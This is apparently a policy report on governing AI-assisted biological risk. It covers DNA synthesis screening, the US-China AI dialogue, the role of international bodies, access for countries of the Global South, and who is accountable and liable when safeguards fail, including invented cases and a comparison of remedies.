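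Governments can only recognise each other's audits if the audits test for the same thing. Zakaria and colleagues report that regulators and suppliers use different lists of dangerous sequences, minimum lengths and rules for handling a suspicious order. A practical start would be for governments to recognise each other's test results for screening software, since everyone can run the same sequences. Customer checks depend on local records, so these would be left to each country. Each government should keep the right to send its own test orders and to suspend recognition if screening fails to catch them.

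### Whether the US-China dialogue covers biology

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that analysts had named AI-designed bioweapons as a concern for both men. After they met again in Washington in September, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with a channel for reporting AI incidents and first talks due in November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

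The September announcement made biology a possible topic but did not commit either side to discussing it. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future discussions could address the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected something narrower, such as a way to warn the other country when an AI agent breaks into its computer systems.

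Wormuth, writing for NTI, wants biosecurity high on the agenda, and ChinaTalk makes a good case for starting with DNA screening. Each country benefits from checking its own suppliers whatever the other does, so screening carries little of the risk found in arms control, where a country that keeps its promise can end up weaker than one that cheats. The two governments could adopt rules separately and show each other the results.

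Exchanging warnings about suspicious customers would be much harder. Hopkins writes that mistrust can block such exchanges, and that the discovery of an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas run by Chinese nationals led to calls for tighter measures, especially on Chinese suppliers. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would have to make their companies report serious incidents before an incident channel could work. The same applies to DNA orders, and China does not require the screening that would produce such reports.

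American and Chinese specialists have already agreed on a modest programme. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which grew out of an unofficial dialogue among American, Chinese and other experts, recommends that governments establish DNA screening policies and name one agency as the contact point for other governments on AI and biology. Its endorsers include Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The participants spoke only for themselves, so the document does not commit either government. But a contact point would cost little, and officials would know whom to call about a dangerous DNA order that crosses the border.

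### What international bodies can and cannot do

IBBIS maps suppliers, gives away screening software and brings companies together to agree on standards, work that no government has taken on for the whole world. *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* (Peresson, 2025) lists the World Health Organization, ISO and the office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention among the bodies IBBIS works with. IBBIS based its software in Switzerland so that nobody would associate the tool with one country's system. However, IBBIS cannot inspect a supplier that refuses to cooperate or punish one that ships a dangerous order. Much of the evidence on gaps in screening also comes from IBBIS, whose staff co-wrote both the Indian study and the paper by Zakaria and colleagues, so governments that plan to base laws on these figures should pay someone else to repeat the count.

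NTI's AIxBio Global Forum is a place to discuss AI and biology together. NTI's *Exploring AI-Biosecurity Governance in the Global South* suggests that poorer countries use it to press for risk assessments and regulation in the countries where companies develop the models. The forum cannot bind anyone, so its proposals matter only if a government or company adopts them.

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 and binds the countries that have joined it. It also gives them a basis for national criminal laws, such as India's 2005 act on weapons of mass destruction. But the treaty places duties on states, so it cannot set rules for which orders a DNA supplier must check. It also has no standing system for verifying compliance. Hindustan Times reports that talks on inspections collapsed in 2001. *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick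 and Barton, 2024) describes the convention's staff and resources as meagre.

Talks on strengthening the treaty continue in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027. INHR proposes a process to give member states scientific advice on AI and other new technologies. The advice would help countries with few specialists, and the process should be easier to negotiate than inspections because no country would have to open its laboratories. Neither this process nor DNA screening would reveal a secret state weapons programme.

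### Countries with few laboratories and little say

Countries with the least influence over these rules may find them hardest to meet. NTI examined 141 countries in the Global South around 2024 and found that only 27% had a national AI strategy, and that none of those strategies addressed biosecurity. Hebbeler, Ameneiros and D'Amico warn in *How to build a bioeconomy that is responsible, inclusive and resilient* that innovation will remain uneven if only a handful of countries write the rules and control the infrastructure.

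Cost is one obstacle. Zakaria and colleagues fear that guidance aimed at AI-designed sequences will set a standard many suppliers cannot reach, and that those suppliers will give up on screening altogether. They propose that suppliers start with a basic sequence check, simple questions about the customer and proper records, then add more advanced methods in steps. This is sensible as long as each step has a deadline. Without one, a low starting requirement could become permanent, and attackers would learn which countries had stopped there. Cheaper customer checks would make the deadlines more realistic. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18.

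Stricter screening could also bring more refusals. Suppose a scientist at a small institute in Kenya orders part of a local virus to develop a diagnostic test. A European supplier may not recognise the institute, and the scientist may have few publications. A refusal could end the project if no local company makes the DNA. Suppliers should therefore accept confirmation from a national authority or a known biosafety officer, explain what evidence is missing and offer an appeal with a fixed deadline. India already requires every organisation that conducts genetic experiments to obtain clearance from a biosafety committee and upload it to a government portal. If officials let suppliers check those clearances, Indian scientists could readily prove that their work was genuine.

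Access to AI models raises a similar problem. The American order on Claude Fable 5 applied to all foreign nationals, whatever their work. Countries without access to advanced models may fall behind in developing vaccines and tests while still facing diseases that people elsewhere used AI to help create. Managed access would be fairer to these countries if reviewers judged applicants on their safeguards and purpose, and if some reviewers came from poorer countries.

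A commentary in Hindustan Times suggests that India could sell or share affordable screening, as it did with digital identity and payments. Indian staff would help small suppliers and laboratories in India and abroad to run free screening software, and a separate body would check that it worked. India's large drug industry is used to foreign inspectors, and some countries might accept an Indian provider more readily than an American or European one.

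India has little DNA screening of its own so far. Its export controls cover some dangerous genetic material, but no rule requires suppliers to screen domestic orders. Another 21 Indian companies resell DNA, often from large US-based firms. Those firms may screen the sequences, but Namdeo and Ameneiros could not determine whether the firms' Indian distributors and subsidiaries screen orders or customers. They recommend a national list of sequences of concern and a certification scheme, with public research money going increasingly to certified suppliers. Under their proposal, India would make screening compulsory if too few suppliers joined. Foreign regulators would also have to accept Indian certificates, but they are unlikely to do so until Indian suppliers have passed independent test orders at home.

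## Finding who answers when a safeguard fails

A supplier can pass every test order and still ship something dangerous a week later. Whether anyone is accountable depends on decisions other people made long before. An accountability gap exists when a failure is foreseeable but nobody has a duty to prevent it, nobody can detect a breach of that duty, or nobody can impose a consequence. Designers can look for these gaps before an accident by asking four questions about each safeguard.

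### Four questions to ask of any safeguard

**Who had the duty?** The answer should name a company, an office or a person, and the law, contract or grant term that bound them. Guidance that a supplier "should" screen its orders does not create a duty.

Someone needs to receive evidence of a breach as part of their normal work, because an official who would have to ask for the right file to find it probably won't ask.

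**Who can impose a consequence?** This party needs both the legal power and a realistic willingness to use it.

**Who can compensate for the harm or correct the mistake?** Victims may need money, a company may need to withdraw a model, and a researcher whom officials wrongly blocked may need their access restored.

Designers should write the name of one office beside each question, then ask that office whether it accepts the role. They should also ask who would notice if the office did nothing. An answer such as "government and industry" usually means each expects the other to act.

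### Three invented cases

In the first case, a small private laboratory funded by a wealthy individual buys a sequence of concern from a supplier that does not screen. An accident at the laboratory makes several neighbours seriously ill.

In the second, a company tests a general-purpose AI model, follows its own safety framework and releases the model. Eight months later, researchers find that the model gives beginners serious help, and police learn that one user has already injured people with a biological agent.

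In the third case, a university trains a biological AI model without data on dangerous viruses and publishes the weights. Strangers train it on the missing data and share the altered model anonymously. A biosecurity researcher finds a copy a year later, when no one is known to have misused it.

The table compares the United States with the European Union. The EU entries draw on the AI Act, the proposed Biotech Act and the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

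| Case | Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private laboratory | Duty | Reasonable care, but no general federal duty to screen | Similar now; the Biotech Act would require screening |
| | Sight of the breach | The supplier and its staff | The same now; national inspectors under the Biotech Act |
| | Consequence | A court, after an injury | A court now; national authorities as well under the Biotech Act |
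| | Compensation or correction | The laboratory and supplier, if they have the money | The same |
| Model that passed its tests | Duty | Reasonable care, and state duties to follow the company's own framework | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| | Sight of the breach | The company and its chosen testers; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | The AI Office, which can demand information and test the model |
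| | Consequence | State attorneys general, if the company broke a rule; courts | The Commission, which can fine the company or restrict the model |
| | Compensation or correction | The company can restrict the model; victims must win a negligence or product claim | The company can restrict the model; victims can claim for defective software |
| Altered open model | Duty | The university must follow its grant terms; the strangers have no specific duty | Similar, because the AI Act exempts models built solely for research |
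| | Sight of the breach | Nobody has the job of looking | Nobody has the job of looking |
| | Consequence | The funder, if the university broke its terms | The same |
| | Compensation or correction | Hosting sites can delete their copies; nobody can recall the rest | The same; the directive excludes non-commercial open-source software |

The second case shows that a company can follow every rule and still cause harm, so a state attorney general may have no violation to punish.

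Many of the American gaps arise because the rules are scattered. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reported in July 2026 that, apart from the Federal Select Agent Program, no single federal law governs biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties. That programme covers only certain pathogens and toxins, so it would help in the first case only if the laboratory's material was among them. The service repeated the finding in November, after the White House issued its new DNA policy, NSTM-6, and noted that the policy places duties on suppliers and customers but not necessarily on the developers of the AI tools used to create a design. Legis1, summarising the July version, concludes that no federal agency has clear authority over the area where AI, biological research and synthetic biology meet.

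### What victims would have to prove

A victim who sues for negligence in the United States has to show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, breached it and caused the injury. A product liability claim depends mainly on whether the product was defective, and sometimes succeeds without proof of carelessness.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the better foundation for AI developers' liability because it is flexible and takes account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. He also wants courts to let a jury hear some cases without further evidence of carelessness, such as when a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. That could help victims in the second case, but it is a proposal for changing the law.

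Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* treated one as a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open in that case. The parties settled before the court decided the merits. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, most of them about psychological harm. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in those cases.

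A dispute in Florida is closer to biological misuse because it concerns a user's crime against other people. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in October to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the company was seeking dismissal of amended suits on 25 November. If the argument about factual information succeeds, a developer could also use it in a biological case, since much of the information in a dangerous answer may already be public.

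Foreseeability is another obstacle. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that developers may say they could not have predicted a harm, or that a user who jailbreaks a model breaks the chain of causation. The jailbreak argument looks weak for a company that expects jailbreaks, as OpenAI does, and a specific warning would weaken it further. Reason's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes a complaint alleging that OpenAI's software closed a man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and that an employee restored it the next day. The man's former girlfriend says he then used ChatGPT to harass her. These allegations do not concern a biological attack.

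If knowing about a warning sign makes a company easier to sue, the company has a reason not to look for one. Ramakrishnan regards this as a basic flaw in relying on lawsuits, because society depends on developers to discover and disclose poorly understood risks. He wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' work before an accident happens. A proposal in Lawfare would combine close review before release with product liability afterwards, as the United States does for medicines.

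Existing law fits DNA suppliers more easily in one respect, because they sell a physical product. But the DNA in the first case was exactly what the customer ordered, so victims would probably do better to argue that the supplier was negligent in selling it. Universities also owe reasonable care, though state immunity can limit claims against public ones. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the areas where product liability may not apply. If it doesn't, victims of an altered model would be left with a difficult negligence claim against the university or a claim against strangers they cannot find.

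### Why a large increase in risk may not prove cause

In most American civil cases, victims must show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused their injury. This is hard to prove when an AI model helps someone who might have succeeded without it.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success without a model and a 14% chance with it. The model makes success 1.4 times as likely, which matches the central estimate in the laboratory trial with novices. Of every 14 attacks that succeed with the model, ten would have succeeded without it. The chance that any one of them depended on the model is therefore 4 in 14, or 29%. To get above 50% on statistics alone, victims would have to show that the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success.

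A developer could therefore add substantially to the total danger and still win each case. Conversation records may give victims stronger evidence, for example by showing that the model corrected a mistake the attacker had failed to fix for months. Victims cannot use those records if the company deleted them or the attacker ran an open-weight model at home.

Even good records may not show which of several possible causes led to an accident. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the detailed investigation of Uber's fatal self-driving test crash in Arizona in 2018. Such an investigation may still not establish whether the cause was poor human oversight, inadequate sensor programming or a broader flaw in the AI. In a biological accident, the fault could also lie with a DNA supplier, a laboratory or a second AI model.

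The EU's revised product liability directive makes some claims easier to prove. It treats software as a product, and courts can presume a causal link between a defect and an injury if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the link is likely. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. But the victim still has to connect the injury to a defect, and a company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

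### What following a standard is worth in court

In the United States, following an official standard is useful evidence of reasonable care, but it does not normally guarantee that a defendant will win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radios, even though most of the industry did not provide them. A DNA supplier would be unwise to assume that a lax industry custom protects it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* similarly notes that an accepted professional practice must stand up to "logical scrutiny".

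An AI company's own framework should count for less than an independent standard, because the company chose the threshold. A court could reasonably ask who wrote the standard, whether it covered the harm that occurred, and whether the company knew of a weakness that the tests missed. Legislators who want to give legal protection to companies that comply with a standard should limit it to standards that others wrote and checked, and end it once a company learns that its safeguard has failed.

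False claims of compliance are easier to punish than a failure to prevent an attack. According to Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026), the logistics company LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had not applied required cybersecurity controls on two Navy contracts. The score it gave itself differed dramatically from the one government assessors gave it. The government used the False Claims Act, which also backs NSTM-6, so a university could face a similar case even if no one was hurt. The private laboratory could not face such a case because it took no federal money.

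State consumer law may make AI companies answerable for some safeguard failures. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. The same approach could apply to a misleading claim about biological safeguards.

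### Whether insurance would make companies more careful

The amount a company can lose in a lawsuit may be tiny compared with the damage it can do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* gives a common but disputed test of negligence, P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the loss and B is the cost of preventing it. In an invented example, a supplier's failure to screen creates a one-in-a-million chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so refusing to spend $100,000 on screening would be negligent under this test.

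But if the supplier owns only $5 million, it cannot pay more than that, so its own expected loss is $5 a year. That gives it almost no financial reason to spend the $100,000. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can sometimes make companies more careful by inspecting them, charging careless ones more and refusing to cover those without basic safeguards. Insurance can also make companies less careful because the insurer will pay for the damage, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect. Critics have found that some insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged customers to hide information.

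Trout proposes requiring leading AI companies to carry insurance for catastrophes, but not for routine claims. A specialised insurer would cover a few major developers, which would preferably own it jointly. Joint ownership would give each company a reason to watch the others, since all would share the losses. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and says the company did not fund the research.

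If the small supplier had to carry $1 billion of insurance, victims could claim far more money, but the insurer's expected payout would still be only $1,000 a year. That is too little to pay for a serious inspection, let alone justify $100,000 of screening. Mandatory insurance for DNA suppliers would therefore help compensate victims, but legislators would still need to require screening directly. Insurance would also do nothing about anonymous people who alter an open model.

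The Trump administration has sent mixed signals about liability. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, as telling developers whose AI hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". His task force is considering mandatory incident reports and is due to send recommendations to the President by about 1 February 2027. But Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reports that task force officials later urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that companies would report them. Extending that relief to biological incidents would be risky if it protected companies from liability for the safeguard failure itself as well as for reporting it.

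### When the government is the one that fails

Officials can also miss deadlines, approve bad safeguards and block good research. The four questions apply to them too, although the answers are often weaker.

The White House had a clear duty to replace its DNA screening framework by a set deadline, but it faced almost no consequence for missing it. On 24 June 2026, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the director of OSTP, the White House science office, to report on the office's progress by 17 July. Legis1 reports that on 16 July the Congressional Research Service still could not determine whether OSTP had finished either the replacement or a related task on pathogen research.

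The deadline came from an executive order, and such orders normally state that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court. A deadline in a statute is stronger because the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, lets anyone harmed by the delay ask a court to order a specific action that the law requires. Congress could also specify what happens if an agency is late, for example by keeping the previous standard in force and publishing an independent body's technical guidance as a temporary default.

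If a federal agency approves a weak screening tool, people harmed as a result may be unable to sue, because the government is generally immune from claims over judgements that its officials are free to make. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed the family of a baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine to pursue a claim that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. By the same reasoning, NIST would be easier to hold responsible for skipping a mandatory test than for setting a pass mark too low. Drafters who want accountability should therefore prescribe the essential steps of a test, even if they leave the technical methods flexible.

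Compensation may matter less here than quick correction. If NIST discovers that a verified tool misses a class of dangerous sequences, it should suspend the tool and have suppliers run their past orders through a better one. Suppliers could then use their records to identify which customers had received anything the first tool missed.

The Administrative Procedure Act lets a researcher who loses federal funding by mistake ask a court to set aside an arbitrary decision, but usually does not let them recover money for the lost work. A court case may also take longer than the project. Agencies should therefore offer a fast independent review and let harmless parts of the research continue during it. If a private supplier refuses to fill a researcher's order, the researcher cannot bring this kind of lawsuit because no agency made the decision. Export-control law also exempts decisions such as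 the order on Claude Fable 5 from most ordinary court review.

### Finding out what happened when the facts are secret

Secrecy can keep a dangerous method from the public, but it can also spare officials embarrassment. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a fatal plane crash from the victims' widows. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and revealed little or nothing about the secret equipment on board. Where the law allows, judges in biosecurity cases should read the disputed evidence in private before accepting that all of it must stay secret.

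Congressional committees can demand documents and question officials in closed session, but an agency can ignore a letter from a single senator. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, can examine classified programmes and publish an unclassified account. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) already compares American oversight with that of selected G20 countries. GAO could next audit whether NIST tests as many suppliers as it planned, and whether its hidden tests are hard enough, without publishing any sequences.

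Journalists can reveal failures that nobody had a duty to report, as the *Wall Street Journal* did with ChatGPT users who asked about poisons. But they depend on sources who are willing to talk, and they may not be able to judge whether a technical detail is safe to print. An agency could reduce both problems by giving reporters access to an independent scientist who can explain a failure without describing how to repeat it.

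### Choosing among the remedies

Each of the four main proposals would answer different questions.

| Remedy | What it would improve | Which invented case it would help most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lead agency | Duty and consequence | Private laboratory | One agency's mistake or capture would affect the whole system |
| Independent investigation board | Sight of the breach and correction | Model that passed its tests | It acts after something has gone wrong |
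| Mandatory insurance | Compensation | Private laboratory | Cover may be far smaller than the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Sight of the breach | Model that passed its tests, if staff knew of a fault | It needs an insider who knows and is willing to speak |

NTI (2025) recommends that Congress create a national agency for bioscience and biotechnology, because the current division of responsibility leaves gaps in oversight. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from Texas A&M's Bush School, would keep such an agency separate from any department that funds, conducts or promotes life sciences research. The separation matters because a funder may be reluctant to expose a failure in work it paid for. The Senate's DNA screening bill, S. 3741, would take a smaller step. It would require the White House to identify gaps in oversight and opportunities to consolidate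 it, then develop a plan (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

A biosecurity agency that also regulated AI would face more opposition. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Congress could avoid part of that opposition by giving the agency power over laboratories and DNA suppliers and leaving AI model tests with CAISI. The agency and CAISI would then need a written rule for cases that involve both.

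An investigation board could work like the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines aviation accidents and recommends changes but cannot fine anyone. US law bars the use of that board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for people to be candid. A biosecurity board would need power to preserve chat records, DNA orders and the exact version of a model, since a company could otherwise update the model before anyone examined it. It should also investigate near misses. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* lists a Life Sciences Research Security Board among its options. Congress has considered creating that board, but it would mainly review risky research before the research began.

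Whistleblowers can reveal what an outside investigator would not think to request. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta lab executives accused in $13.7M Medicare scheme* describes a False Claims Act case that a former laboratory manager started over unnecessary medical tests. The government settled with the laboratory company and its owner for $14.3 million and later joined the manager's lawsuit, but it has not proved its claims against two former executives. The alleged scheme ran from 2019 to 2021, and five years passed before the government joined the lawsuit, which would be far too slow for a biosecurity warning.

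The False Claims Act applies only where federal money is involved, and California's protection for AI workers covers only some employees. A broader law should protect staff at DNA suppliers, private laboratories, universities and outside testers, including contractors and students. It should let them report classified or dangerous details to a cleared official without first telling their employer. This would cost little and could take effect before Congress agrees on a new agency.

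The altered university model would remain the hardest case, because there is no company to insure and perhaps no insider to report it. A lead agency could at least assign a named office to search for dangerous versions of public models, ask hosting sites to remove them and warn DNA suppliers.
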